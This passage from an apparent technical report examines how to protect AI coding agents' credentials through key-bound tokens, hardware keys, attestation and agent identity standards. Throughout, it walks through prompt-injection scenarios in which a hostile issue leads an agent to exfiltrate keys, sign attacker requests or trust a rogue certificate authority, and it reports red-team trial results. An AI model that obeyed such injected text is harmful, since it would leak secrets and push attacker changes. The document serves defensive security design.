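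The defence is a nonce, an unpredictable value that the service chooses and the client must include in its proof. If the harness sends a proof without one, the code host refuses the request and returns a nonce, and the harness signs a new proof that includes it. Because the nonce is unpredictable, nobody can sign a valid proof before the service issues it. The code host can send the next nonce with a successful response, which saves a round trip. It may accept the same nonce several times, provided that it still rejects any proof whose unique number has already been used. A nonce can also contain the server's time, so that the service need not rely on the client's clock.

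Nonces are optional. The standard recommends short-lived access tokens for services that don't use them, because each proof contains the hash of a specific token and becomes useless when that token expires. Expiry is therefore still useful after a company adopts key binding. Neither measure stops malicious code that stays on the machine from requesting a new signature whenever the service supplies a new nonce.

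### Attack A with the key in a file

Suppose the harness saves its access token and private key in the same folder, and the model can run commands that read the folder. The attacker posts the issue from attack A, and the model sends both files to the attacker's address.

The attacker can now sign valid proofs on any computer. Nonces do not help, because the attacker can include each new one as the harness would. If the folder also contains a refresh token tied to the same key, the attacker can keep getting access tokens until somebody revokes the refresh token. Key binding has given the company almost no protection against this attack and may have made it falsely confident.

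A key stored in a file still protects against thieves who can't read that file. A hostile server or an overly detailed log may record the token and a proof, but the client never sends the key to either. The login-software company WorkOS claims in the title of its guide *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026) that key-bound tokens make token theft "a non-event". This is nearly true when only the token leaks, but it is wrong when the thief can read the folder where the client keeps its key.

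### Attack A with the key in the harness

Now suppose the harness runs under a different user account from the model's tools, or on a different machine, and no command the model runs can read the harness's files or memory. When the model asks to open a pull request, the harness builds the request, adds the token and proof, sends it, and returns only the result.

The attacker posts the same issue. The model may follow its instructions completely and search every file and environment variable within reach, but it has no access to the key, so no wording can make it send the key. This control passes Anthropic's test against theft by injected text because the attacker gains nothing by being more patient or persuasive.

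Keeping an ordinary bearer token in the harness would also defeat this version of the attack, so much of the protection comes from separating the credential from the model. But a bearer token has to leave the harness with every request. Ganesan points out that vaults and proxies can keep secrets out of the model's input, but the secrets remain bearer tokens. If the code host returned an error message that repeated the request's headers, the harness might pass the message to the model, which could post it publicly. An attacker who read the post would have a working credential if it contained a bearer token, but only a token and a used proof if the harness used DPoP. The used proof is worthless if the code host records unique numbers, and otherwise works only at one address for a short time.

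The harness must not sign whatever the model gives it. If it offered a general signing function and returned the result, injected text could make the model request a proof for the code host and post it along with any leaked token. In Ganesan's design, a separate background program holds a different key for each service. The harness takes the service's address from the live connection, so the model can request an action but cannot choose which service the signature is for. If an attacker lures the agent to an unfamiliar server, the agent has no key for that server.

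The separation must also cover everything the model can start. If the harness runs under the same user account as the agent, every command and package the agent runs may have access to the harness's files. Ganesan therefore requires the key-holding program to run outside the agent's account or sandbox, and to sign only for processes that it launched. He concedes that this check is weaker on systems that cannot reliably establish which program started which.

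A security chip can stop malicious code from copying the key, but the code can still request signatures while the agent is online. Fett and colleagues describe another attack, in which the code silently starts a new login and ties the resulting token to the attacker's own key. The harness can block this by also keeping the login session out of the code's reach. These measures don't prevent attack B, in which the harness itself signs the request the attacker wants.

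### Key binding in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) still relies on bearer tokens in its current authorization rules. *Authorization* (2026), in the 28 July revision that WorkOS described as current in September, requires clients to send the access token in a header that begins with the word "Bearer". Authorization is optional in MCP, and these rules cover only servers that a client reaches over HTTP. A tool server that runs locally and communicates through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from environment variables. Attack A starts with a search of those variables, so the credentials are exposed unless the harness keeps them away from the model's commands.

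The Model Context Protocol's companion page, *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), addresses token theft with secure storage, short-lived access tokens and regular replacement of refresh tokens. It does not mention DPoP or mutual TLS, although implementers must also follow the security section of the OAuth 2.1 draft.

The page describes tokens as "bound" to their audience, meaning that each token names the server it is for, not that it is tied to a key. An MCP server must refuse tokens meant for any other server and must never pass a client's token on. A hostile MCP server therefore cannot reuse a token elsewhere if the other servers follow the rule, but a thief who copies the token can still use it at the server it names. Fett and colleagues considered audience restrictions too cumbersome for many deployments and key binding more robust, but MCP has made the audience check compulsory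 and left key binding for later.

On 22 August, Soria Parra (2026), in *The New MCP Roadmap*, announced priorities for the next release of the Model Context Protocol specification and beyond. The maintainers plan to finalize a DPoP specification and get developers to adopt it. According to the protocol's roadmap, an Agent Identity Working Group that is still forming is responsible for this work, and existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens. The list of changes since the July revision contains only minor items, none about key binding. Even a finished DPoP extension would probably not change local tool servers, because a DPoP proof is sent in an HTTP header.

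A company that uses MCP may be able to protect its refresh tokens sooner. The DPoP standard allows an issuer to tie only the refresh token to a key and keep issuing ordinary bearer access tokens. MCP servers would not need to change, because they never receive the refresh token, but the issuer and the harness would both have to support DPoP. A thief who copied both tokens but not the key could use the access token until it expired but could not renew it.

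## Keys held in hardware and proof of the machine's state

Moving a private key from a file into the harness protects it from the model, but not from malicious code that can read the harness's memory. Such code cannot copy a hardware-bound key, because a security chip or a protected part of the processor creates the key, signs with it, and never releases it to other software. The hardware can also sign a record of what software the machine started, which an issuer can check before it hands out a token. But the hardware signs for any program that has access to it, including malicious ones.

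### Four kinds of hardware

With most of this hardware, the harness asks the device for a new key pair, and the device returns the public key and a handle, a reference that contains no secret. When the harness needs a signature, it sends the handle and a hash of the request, and the device computes the signature internally. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) apply this arrangement to agents that sign code and documents. They note that a company can import an existing key, but that the guarantee is strongest for a key the device generated, because somebody may have copied an imported key beforehand.

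| Hardware | Where it is | How it creates and uses a key |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Platform Module (TPM) | A chip or firmware in most recent PCs and many servers | Creates the key and signs inside the TPM; any copy on disk is encrypted so that only the same TPM can load it |
| Secure Enclave | A separate processor inside Apple's chips | Creates the key and signs inside the enclave; an app receives only an encrypted form that no other enclave can use |
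| Hardware security module (HSM) | A tamper-resistant card or network appliance | Creates, stores and uses keys inside the module, for one machine or many |
| Confidential-computing processor | Cloud servers, for instance with AMD or Intel chips | Encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine; software inside that machine creates the key and signs |

A confidential-computing processor keeps the cloud provider's staff and other customers out of a virtual machine's memory, but software inside the virtual machine can use the memory that holds the key. If the model's tools run in the same virtual machine as the signing program, a malicious package with enough privileges can read the key. The company can avoid this by running the signing program in a separate protected environment.

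Each machine needs a credential to log in to a shared hardware security module (HSM). A thief who copied that credential could not take the key, but might be able to use the credential on another computer to request signatures.

Many cloud machines have a virtual TPM, which is software that imitates the chip. In *Condition-Bounded Credentials for Workload and Agent Identity*, Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary (2026) warn that a snapshot or clone of the virtual machine can include the virtual TPM's keys, which are then only as safe as that copy. To prevent this, the provider has to tie the virtual TPM to one running machine and stop anyone from restoring an earlier state.

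### Attestation, step by step

A signature alone does not show whether the key that made it is in hardware, because a software key produces signatures of the same form. Attestation can prove that it is. A TPM can use another key, which the manufacturer vouches for, to sign a statement that it created the first key and will not export it. It can also sign a statement about the software the machine has started.

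The IETF's general architecture for attestation, RFC 9334, separates the machine that produces the evidence, the verifier that evaluates it, and the service that relies on the result. If the example company runs its coding agent on a cloud machine with a TPM, attestation has four steps.

1. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, each component hashes the next one before running it and adds the hash to a register in the TPM. Software cannot set the register to a value of its choice. It can only extend it by this rule: **new value = hash(old value, measurement of the next component)**.
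2. **Signed evidence.** The verifier sends a nonce, and the TPM signs the register values together with it. This signed statement is called a quote.
3. **Appraisal.** The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's statements about the TPM's keys. It confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the register values with reference values, which are those that the approved software should produce.
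4. **Release.** The verifier reports the result to the issuer, which releases a token or a key only if the result meets its policy.

If an attacker has altered the machine's boot image, the hash of the altered component changes the final register value. The attacker cannot restore the expected value by loading more software, because that would require finding an input that makes the hash function produce one particular result. The machine therefore fails step 3 and receives no credentials, provided the company took its reference values from a clean build.

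Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested the sequence on a software-emulated TPM. He extended one register with a value standing for the model file and included a hash of the agent's recorded action in the data that the TPM signed. The verifier accepted a fresh quote from the approved state. It reported a mismatch when he changed that value, and it rejected both an old quote sent in reply to a new nonce and a forged record attached to a genuine quote. The test shows that the checks work together in emulation, but it did not cover real hardware or changes to an actual model file.

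Attestation can cover very different amounts of software. *AI Identity* (2026) describes TPM attestation as a record of the host's boot sequence and configuration, while a protected execution environment can prove that it is running specific, unmodified code. For an agent in the cloud, that code can include the harness. On a developer's laptop, an attestation that confirms the firmware and operating system does little to help decide which of the running programs should get a signature.

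### The Agent Authenticator

The Agent Authenticator, Ganesan's design for agent logins, combines hardware keys and attestation with a signing service outside the agent. It is modeled on the passkey, a key pair that replaces a password at one website. The browser determines which site a passkey works for, so a fake site that fools the user still cannot collect a usable login. Passkeys normally require a touch, fingerprint or PIN each time, which an agent working alone cannot provide.

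Ganesan treats the model and everything it starts as untrusted. The authenticator runs as a separate program with its own privileges and keeps its keys in secure hardware. One key identifies the authenticator, and another signs its log of the agent's actions. Each agent also gets a separate key for each service, so the key for the code host does not work at the cloud service. On a laptop, that key lasts until the agent's permission expires or somebody revokes it, while in the cloud it lasts for one task. The developer keeps their own passkey.

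To register the coding agent with the code host:

1. The harness asks the code host to register an agent and receives a nonce.
2. The authenticator creates a key pair for the code host alone and produces an attestation that includes the nonce.
3. The developer reads a plain-language summary of what the agent may do and signs it with the passkey. Ganesan calls this signed permission a mandate.
4. The code host checks the attestation and the mandate. It stores the public key as a credential that it can revoke without affecting the developer's own login.

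When the agent later needs to log in:

1. The code host sends a new challenge.
2. The harness passes the challenge to the authenticator with the code host's address, which it takes from the live encrypted connection and not from the model.
3. The authenticator checks that the mandate allows this action at this address. If the mandate marks the action as high-risk, the authenticator first asks the developer to approve it.
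4. It signs a record containing the address, the challenge, the action, the strength of the key's protection, and a counter that rises with every signature.
5. The code host checks each of these and issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key.

The strength of protection appears as one of four assurance levels, so that a service need not understand every manufacturer's form of attestation.

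| Level | Where the key is |
|---|---|
| AL0 | In ordinary software |
| AL1 | In the operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or the agent has only an identity from its cloud provider |
| AL2 | In dedicated secure hardware such as a TPM or Secure Enclave, with no isolation of the machine's other software |
| AL3 | In a protected execution environment that also isolates the agent's code, with attestation of the harness |

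A service could then set a rule such as "publishing requires AL2 and human approval". Laptops would typically reach AL2, and confidential-computing machines AL3. If a session moves from a laptop to the cloud, the cloud agent gets a new key and the laptop's key stays on the laptop. If a service supports none of this, the authenticator could obtain an ordinary token and keep it away from the model, but the action would then count as AL1 at most.

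It is easy to infer too much from the levels. AL2 describes where the key is but not which programs can use it to sign, so a laptop infected with malware could accurately report AL2.

The design has also not been built, and Ganesan gives only an informal security analysis, with no figures for speed or usability. A prototype would have to deal with signing delays, which he does not discuss. The code host's token requires a DPoP proof for each request, so the hardware would have to sign every call the agent makes. Sambrook and Sovio measured about 350 milliseconds per signing request on one TPM, compared with about 10 milliseconds on a software emulator. At the TPM's speed, an agent that signs one request at a time could make fewer than three calls a second.

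The counter is the other problem. A code host that receives a counter value no higher than the last one must treat the key as cloned and revoke it. If an agent logs in over two connections at once and the messages arrive out of order, a host that applies this rule literally would lock the agent out even though its key had not been cloned.

### Code signatures and the user's presence

The password manager company 1Password has proposed a simpler arrangement for laptops, in which an application the user has already installed signs identity tokens for agents (Culea, 2026, *Delegated authority, running locally*). The application keeps one key in the Secure Enclave or TPM, and the issuer records the matching public key at installation. Whenever an agent asks for a credential, the application has the operating system check who signed the calling program's code. If the publisher is the expected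 one, the application issues an identity token that names the agent and lasts at most ten minutes. The agent exchanges that token, together with proof of the user's login, for an access token with a narrower scope than the user's own.

Culea's design in effect checks who published the calling program, while Ganesan's relies mainly on whether the authenticator launched it. Culea also lets credentials leave the signing application. He wants a separate gateway to keep the access token away from the model, but concedes that another program running under the same user account could read tokens from memory while they are valid. To limit the damage, he gives local agents no refresh tokens.

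Culea calls the full architecture aspirational. 1Password for Claude, released in July 2026, already checks the code signature of the connecting application, asks a person to approve each request, and grants short-lived access. It does not yet use the standard identity tokens or exchange them for narrower access tokens.

Nguyen-Huu and colleagues at the security company WinMagic propose a hardware key that works only while attested conditions hold, such as an approved software state. For an agent on its user's own machine, the conditions include the user's verified presence. Once a condition fails, the next attempt to sign fails too, and the service needs no revocation message. The key needs no regular replacement because nobody can copy it.

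The protection takes effect only when the agent next needs the key, so a connection that is already open stays open. An agent that works while its user is away needs permission in advance, and the draft treats this as an exception that should be kept short. The scheme is therefore a poor fit for a coding agent that runs tests overnight. It would also do little against attack B during working hours, when the developer is at the desk and the key is available. *Condition-Bound Keys for Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and DPoP* (Nikitin and O'Leary, August 2026) extended the idea to both of those methods. Like the first proposal, it is the company's own draft and not an agreed standard.

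### Evidence from human logins

The field evidence for hardware-bound keys comes from human users rather than AI agents, and it is weaker than vendors' confidence suggests. *Security Friction Quotient for Zero Trust Identity Policy with Empirical Validation* (2025) reports a 12-week passkey rollout to 1,200 users, during which no employee lost control of an account. It gives no takeover rate for the period before passkeys or for a comparison group. Even if 3 in every 1,200 users normally had an account taken over in 12 weeks, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no takeovers. The rollout provides better evidence about convenience. Support tickets fell from 12.8 to 0.6 per 100 users a week, and the share of users who logged in at the first attempt stayed at 98%.

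The same paper describes its results as consistent with earlier large deployments of security keys, small devices that hold login keys. Google Cloud goes further and claims that passkeys and security keys "virtually eliminate" password-based threats. Google sells its own security key, but there is good technical reason to expect a large effect, because the user has no password to type into a fake site.

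Attackers can get around a passkey if they control enough of the equipment. Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026), in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, built two such attacks. In one, a corrupted login device generated keys that the attacker already knew. In the other, the attacker changed the list of certificate authorities that the browser trusts and impersonated the website. They concluded that both attacks take substantial effort and that the claim of phishing resistance "largely holds true".

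The certificate attack matters for agents because the Agent Authenticator also relies on an address taken from an encrypted connection. A coding agent runs commands on its machine, so injected text might persuade it to add the attacker's certificate authority to the ones the harness trusts. The harness would then report the attacker's server as the genuine code host. To prevent this, the harness needs a list of trusted authorities that the agent cannot change.

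Passkeys secure the login, but the website then gives the browser a cookie, which is a bearer token for the session. According to *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026), earlier research found that passkeys stop conventional credential phishing, but session tokens can still be stolen. Chrome's Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) address that theft. Chrome creates a separate key for each session, in the TPM on Windows or the Secure Enclave on a Mac, and the website issues short-lived cookies. To get a new cookie, Chrome must sign a challenge with the session's key, so a thief on another computer loses access when the stolen cookie expires.

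DBSC is the credential for human users that most resembles an agent's hardware-bound key, because Chrome signs without asking the user. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) reports that Google saw "a significant reduction in session theft" after an early rollout, but gives no figure, sample size or method of comparison. In the discussion of Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026), a Google engineer hoped the company would publish case studies. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that the feature was on by default for business users of Chrome on Windows. The mechanism is convincing, but outsiders cannot yet tell how much theft it prevents.

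Several of these benefits do not carry over to agents:

- A passkey's touch or fingerprint makes silent use by malware harder. A company that removes this step so that an agent can work alone also loses the protection.
- Google's *Prevent cookie theft with session binding* limits enforcement of DBSC to desktop web apps and excludes APIs, which are what agents mostly call.
- The designers of DBSC expect malware that has to act on the victim's own computer to be easier to detect. On an agent's machine, rapid automated requests are normal, so malicious ones stand out less.
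- A browser needs a signature only when it renews a cookie, while an agent may need one for every call. Google's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* warns that frequent renewals may exceed the TPM's rate limits. Chrome can then fall back on a long-lived cookie if the website still provides one. An agent that fell back on a long-lived bearer token in the same way would lose the benefit of the hardware key.

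### Signatures for the wrong program

Malicious code that cannot copy a key may still be able to use it. W3C's draft web standard *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025) states that any program running as the user will likely still be able to sign with the key. A malicious package on the developer's laptop could ask the TPM to sign a login and then use the resulting access. This is still better for the company than a stolen key, because the attacker needs continuing access to the laptop to get new signatures, and the company can cut off that access by disconnecting the laptop.

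A signing service could refuse such requests if it could verify which program sent them. Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems cannot attest to the calling program's identity. His authenticator checks that it launched the program, but this is only a software control, and an attacker with administrator rights can defeat it.

An attacker may also be able to defeat the check without administrator rights. When a coding agent installs a package, the package's installer descends from a process that the authenticator launched. If the authenticator accepts requests from all descendants, it will sign requests from a malicious installer. It must accept requests only from the harness and prevent other programs from taking over the harness or its connection.

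Code signatures have a similar weakness. Some agents are scripts that run in a general-purpose interpreter such as Node.js, and the operating system may verify only the interpreter, which can also run a malicious script. Malicious code can also start the genuine agent, which would pass the signature check, and give it instructions, as the malicious Nx packages did in 2025 with AI tools already on their victims' machines.

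An agent can also bypass the checks through ordinary developer tools. Sambrook and Sovio warn that if the developer's usual code-signing tools can use the agent's key, the agent can obtain a signature by running `git commit` from the command line. They advise giving people and agents separate keys and keeping people's signing configuration off any machine where an agent can run commands.

Sambrook and Sovio also tested whether hardware protection alone stops injected text. They gave three models a tool that signed documents through a hardware-key interface, switched off all their other checks, and hid instructions in the text that the models read. The models signed the attacker's document instead of the right one in 22.2% of 72 trials, and signed an additional document before their main task in 5.6% of 36 trials. In another 36 trials, the private key was in a readable file, and the models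 revealed it 22.2% of the time. When the key was in the signing device, there was no key file for the models to read.

These percentages are not estimates of how often real agents would fail, because the system prompt told the models to follow all instructions, and Sambrook and Sovio excluded a fourth model that almost always resisted. They also ran the attacks on a software emulator and used a real TPM only to check compatibility and speed. But the result shows that moving the key into hardware stops attack A but not attack B.

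None of the 144 attacks succeeded when all the checks were switched on. For the signing attacks, the decisive check compared the document with a hash that the user had registered before the agent read anything. The coding agent's user cannot register a hash for a fix that the agent has not yet written, so the system asks a person to approve the signature.

### What attestation misses about a model

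A cloud machine can pass attestation, with approved firmware, an unmodified harness and the right model file, and still carry out attack B. The stranger's issue arrives as data after the machine has started. It changes nothing that the TPM measured, so quotes taken before and after the model reads it contain the same register values.

Measuring the input would not solve this. The harness could add a hash of every issue to a register, but the verifier would have no reference value to compare it with, because nobody has a list of all harmless bug reports. An auditor also could not reliably check the model's answer by running the model again because, as Sokolov points out, models often choose their words partly at random and may respond differently to the same input. He writes that a perfect appraisal does not show whether anyone authorised an action.

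Attestation is more useful for the harness than for the model. The harness is ordinary software, and if its approved version blocks pushes of private files to public repositories, proof that this version is running is also evidence that the rule is in force. The same proof for a model file shows only that nobody has swapped the model. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) therefore calls for attestation of an agent's capabilities as well as the hardware it runs on.

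*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting to behaviour instead. Its system, AEGIS, which is for agents on shared scientific computing clusters, derives rules from an agent's authorised job and attests to whether the agent's observed actions comply with them. It also looks for patterns across agents on the same cluster. For the coding agent, such rules could expose a connection to an unknown address or an attempt to read an unrelated repository. They would be much less likely to expose a deliberately weak fix, because the developer authorised the agent to write and push a fix.

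## Signed identities for agents

An issuer can use attestation to check where a key is and what software a machine started, but the code host also needs to verify whose key it is. An agent identity is a name for an agent, backed by a key or certificate, that services can verify. It lets the code host distinguish the coding agent from the developer who started it and from a stranger's program that claims the same name. The benefit to the company depends on what the name refers to.

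### What the name refers to

Suppose the company runs 40 copies of the coding agent at once, all with the same model, instructions and tools. Copy 17 reads the attacker's issue and starts posting private files. The security team wants to stop that copy and find out what it did.

| The name refers to | What revoking it stops | What a log entry can establish |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Every agent that uses the model, including other companies' agents | Almost nothing, because unrelated agents share the model |
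| A product, such as a vendor's coding tool | Every copy of the tool, for all its customers | Which vendor's tool made the request |
| A configuration: this company's bug-fixing agent | All 40 copies | Which agent acted, but not which copy |
| A running instance | Copy 17 alone | Which copy acted |
| A responsible owner, such as the company or developer | Everything the owner runs at that service | Who is answerable, but not which program acted |

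*AI Identity* similarly notes that two deployments of the same model have the same model-level identity even if they behave differently. Developers publish descriptions of their models, but these give no cryptographic proof of which model is running. Naming a configuration is more practical, but configurations change. If the company rewrites the agent's instructions and gives it another tool, somebody has to decide whether it is still the same agent. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, asks whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or vary with its task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisations.

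Hardt argues for naming each instance of an agent. An OAuth client identifier usually names an application, so every copy shares it and often shares its credentials too. If each instance has its own name and key, a company with 40 copies running can revoke one and leave the rest running. The issuer must also keep a record that links each name to the instance's instructions and to whoever was responsible for it, so that an auditor who finds months later that the instance opened a pull request can look up both.

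### SPIFFE, step by step

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for naming running programs, called workloads. A name looks like a web address, such as `spiffe://company.example/bug-fixer`. Here `company.example` is the trust domain, the organisation whose issuer certifies the name.

SPIRE, the best-known implementation of the standard, consists of an issuer and a helper program that runs on each machine. The coding agent's harness would get its identity as follows.

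1. The helper proves which machine it is on. On a cloud machine, it can present a document in which the cloud provider has signed the machine's identity. On the company's own hardware, it can use a TPM. The issuer checks this evidence and gives the helper a certificate.
2. An administrator writes a rule at the issuer: a program in the `bug-fixer` container, under the user account `harness`, on a machine in the test cluster, receives the name above.
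3. The harness starts and connects to the helper through a local socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. It sends no password.
4. The helper asks the operating system which process opened the connection, and asks the container platform which container that process belongs to.
5. If those facts match the rule, the harness receives a private key and a certificate, signed by the issuer, that contains the name.
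6. Well before the certificate expires, the helper obtains a new one. By default, SPIRE's certificates last an hour and its tokens five minutes.

Steps 1 and 4 solve the old problem of where to store the first secret, the one a program needs to open the vault that holds its other secrets. Red Hat's agents use a fixed client secret for this. In SPIFFE, the first proof is a set of facts that the cloud provider and operating system report about the machine and the process, so the harness starts without a secret that could be stolen.

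The company therefore has to trust whoever reports those facts and write narrow rules. If a rule checks only the user account, and the model's commands run under the same account as the harness, injected text could lead the model to run a command that connects to the socket and collects a valid certificate with its private key. The model could post both, and attack A would succeed without any stored secret. The company can prevent this by running the model's commands in a separate container that no rule matches.

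A single rule can also match all 40 copies. Each copy then has its own key and certificate, but all the certificates contain the same name, so a service that logs only the name can't tell the copies apart. Deleting the rule stops all 40 from renewing their certificates, but each copy can keep using its current one until it expires. To stop only copy 17, the company needs either a separate rule for each copy or a service that can refuse a particular certificate.

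### AIMS

The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) is extending this approach to agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026), a draft by employees of companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). AIMS is a way to combine SPIFFE, OAuth and other existing standards, not a product or a new protocol. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of how the draft came about, identifies the problem as an "assembly gap", in which the necessary standards existed but each new proposal for agent identity started from scratch.

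In their draft, Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as an ordinary workload that repeatedly calls a language model. Each agent must have exactly one identifier and an expiring credential that proves it controls that identifier. The issuer should check the agent's software and environment before first issuing the credential and at each renewal, and higher-risk agents may need several independent checks. The language model must never have access to the credentials. The draft calls static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity" because they are not tied to a cryptographic key and do not identify anyone.

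Even under AIMS, an agent may hold a bearer token, because the draft lets each deployment choose among several types of credential. SPIFFE certificates and the newer WIMSE tokens require the agent to prove it holds a private key, but anyone who copies a SPIFFE token in the older JWT format can use it.

AIMS is most specific about logs. If the coding agent opened a pull request that exposed a private file, the company's records would have to contain at least:

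- the agent's verified identifier, and the developer for whom it acted
- the repository, the requested action and the decision to allow it
- the time, and a number that links the entry to related requests
- any check of the agent's condition or risk that influenced the decision
- any later revocation, and its cause

The records must also reveal tampering. With them, an investigator could follow the agent's actions across services and separate them from the developer's own.

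In April, *AI Identity* described the document as an individual submission with unfinished security sections. The WIMSE group has since adopted it, and in September 2026 a working-group draft replaced the version by Kasselman and colleagues. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, not that the IETF has approved it.

### AAuth

Hardt objects that SPIFFE and WIMSE operate within one enterprise's trust domain. Two organisations that use SPIFFE can accept each other's certificates only if they agree to do so in advance. The coding agent's company has no such agreement with an outside code host, let alone with services that the agent discovers during a task.

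AAuth, Hardt's alternative, gives each agent instance a name in the style of an email address, such as `aauth:bug-fixer.17@company.example`. The agent creates a key pair and authenticates to an agent provider, the server that manages its identity. The provider issues a token that ties the name to the public key, and he recommends a lifetime of at most 24 hours. The agent then signs every request. A service that has never dealt with the company can check the token using public keys from the provider's domain, so the first request also serves as registration.

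A service may grant access on that basis alone. AAuth also has modes in which a "person server", chosen by the user or organisation, tells the service whom the agent acts for. The tokens the service reads in those modes do not contain the agent's name. The service can still check that each request comes from the same key, but the person server holds the record of which agent did what. The code host therefore can't simply look up copy 17 and block it. If that copy misbehaves, the agent provider revokes its token at the person server, which then has to withdraw the access it granted.

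The AAuth specification does not settle the basic question of whether an agent can issue its own identity. One passage allows self-hosted agents to do so, but the explanation of the design requires a separate provider because self-issued identities would remove a point of control. The specification is also still an individual draft, and it describes all four implementations it lists as exploratory. AAuth is therefore suitable for experiments, but not for replacing a working OAuth system.

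### Web Bot Auth

The coding agent also reads documentation on websites where it has no account. Such sites usually recognise automated visitors by their network address or by a label the software sends. Anyone can fake the label, and cloud customers often share or inherit addresses. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) propose using signatures instead. Their protocol, Web Bot Auth, identifies an agent by the web address where its operator publishes public keys.

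1. The operator publishes the keys at a fixed location on its domain.
2. The agent sends a signed request that names the domain and includes the thumbprint of its key.
3. The website fetches the published keys, unless it already has a copy, and selects the one with that thumbprint.
4. If the signature is valid, the website attributes the request to that address.

The website must store each key together with the address that published it. Otherwise an attacker could publish a key at their own address, visit once so that the site stores the key, and then sign a second request with it while claiming to be a well-known company. A site that looked up keys by thumbprint alone would find the attacker's key, accept the signature and attribute the request to the company. The company could not stop this by changing its own keys, because the site would never fetch them.

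Web Bot Auth signatures can cover much less of a request than AAuth signatures do. They are only required to cover the website's host name and the agent's stated address. The sample request in the draft is valid for about three hours (11,111 seconds), and the recommended maximum is 24 hours. Anyone who captures a signature that covers only the minimum can use it until it expires to request a different page from the same site or submit a form there. An agent can prevent this by signing more of the request. The minimum may be adequate for reading public pages, where an impersonator gains little beyond the agent's reputation, but it would be reckless for pushing code.

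The protocol has no revocation mechanism, so an operator that removes a stolen key from its published list has to wait until websites refresh their copies. The sample list allows websites to keep a copy for a day. Meunier and Major, who work for Cloudflare and Google, published the first working-group version on 1 September 2026, so the protocol is further along than AAuth but still a draft. A companion proposal, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), defines a file in which an operator can describe an agent's purpose and how many requests to expect from it.

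### Decentralized identifiers and registries

A decentralized identifier, or DID, is a name that its owner can create without applying to a central issuer, such as `did:web:company.example`. The middle part, `web`, names the method for finding the identifier's public keys, in this case on a website. Other methods use a blockchain or derive the name from the key itself. To check an agent, a service looks up the keys and asks the agent to sign a challenge. The World Wide Web Consortium made the format a standard in July 2022, so it is more mature than the agent proposals. The standard does not define how agents should use DIDs or what they may access.

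A decentralized identifier (DID) lets an agent prove only that it controls a key. Because an attacker can easily create thousands of identifiers, a service with no record of the agent also needs a signed statement from an issuer it trusts, for example that a particular company owns the agent. The service therefore depends on an issuer again, though the agent can keep its identifier if it changes issuers.

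*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a registry that is meant to make false identities expensive. It would anchor each identity to a security chip where one is available and allow each device at most one identity within a namespace. Someone who wanted a thousand hardware-backed identities in one namespace would have to buy a thousand devices. Agents without such hardware could still register, at a lower level of trust. The one-identity limit suits a robot or a dedicated machine better than the coding agent, because one cloud server might run all 40 copies of that agent.

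Identities in this registry would be permanent. A registrar could cancel the link to a lost or compromised device, but the name and its reputation would remain, so an agent could not escape a bad record. Permanence helps with attribution over many years but is less useful for an instance that exists for only five minutes.

Drake's draft is an individual, experimental proposal that was due to expire on 24 November 2026 unless renewed. Its shared global namespace cannot open until somebody sets up a governing body and selects an operator. Until then, any organisation with a domain name could issue identities under that domain.

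### Identities from Microsoft, Google and Amazon

Companies that run agents in the cloud can also use an identity issued by their cloud provider. The three largest providers introduced such products in 2025. The comparison describes these products as of late 2025, and their defaults may have changed since.

| | What the provider issues | Usual lifetime | Tied to a key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | An account for the agent in the company's directory, and access tokens for it | 60 to 90 minutes per access token | Not by default; the access tokens are bearer tokens |
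| Google Cloud agent identity | A SPIFFE name with a certificate that Google renews, and access tokens | About an hour per access token | Yes, to the certificate, for Google's own services |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity | A workload identity, with a token for fetching stored credentials; calls to Amazon's services use temporary credentials | An hour by default for the temporary credentials of an assumed role | Partly; requests to Amazon carry a signature, but credentials for outside services are often bearer tokens |

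Google's design comes closest to the key-bound tokens that Hardt wants. Amazon's temporary credentials include a secret that the agent uses to sign requests but does not send with them. The secret is an ordinary string in the agent's memory, though, so a thief who copies the full set of credentials can sign requests from another computer until the credentials expire.

Microsoft's agents get their tokens through the template they were created from, called a blueprint. The blueprint holds the credential used to obtain those tokens, and the agents have none of their own. An administrator can disable one agent and leave the others running. But anyone who copied the blueprint's credential could request tokens for all of its agents, so the credential should not be stored as a fixed secret.

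The example company's code host is outside all three clouds, so it doesn't automatically accept any of these identities. If it doesn't accept the agent's cloud identity, the agent has to exchange that identity for a token the code host recognises or use it to fetch a stored token. What a thief can do at the code host then depends on how that token is protected.

### What a verified identity is good for

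The most direct benefit of signed identities is that services can refuse impostors. A program that claims to be the coding agent but cannot sign with the agent's key fails the check, however well it imitates the agent's requests. The check is only as secure as the key, and it works only if the service requires a signature. If the code host also accepts an old API key for the same account, an impostor who has that key can avoid the signature check.

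Separate identities also let the company disable an agent without interrupting its user. If the agent works with the developer's personal token, the company has to revoke that token to stop the agent, which also interrupts the developer and any other tool that relies on the token. Disabling an agent's own identity avoids this, but it takes effect only once services are notified or the agent's credentials expire.

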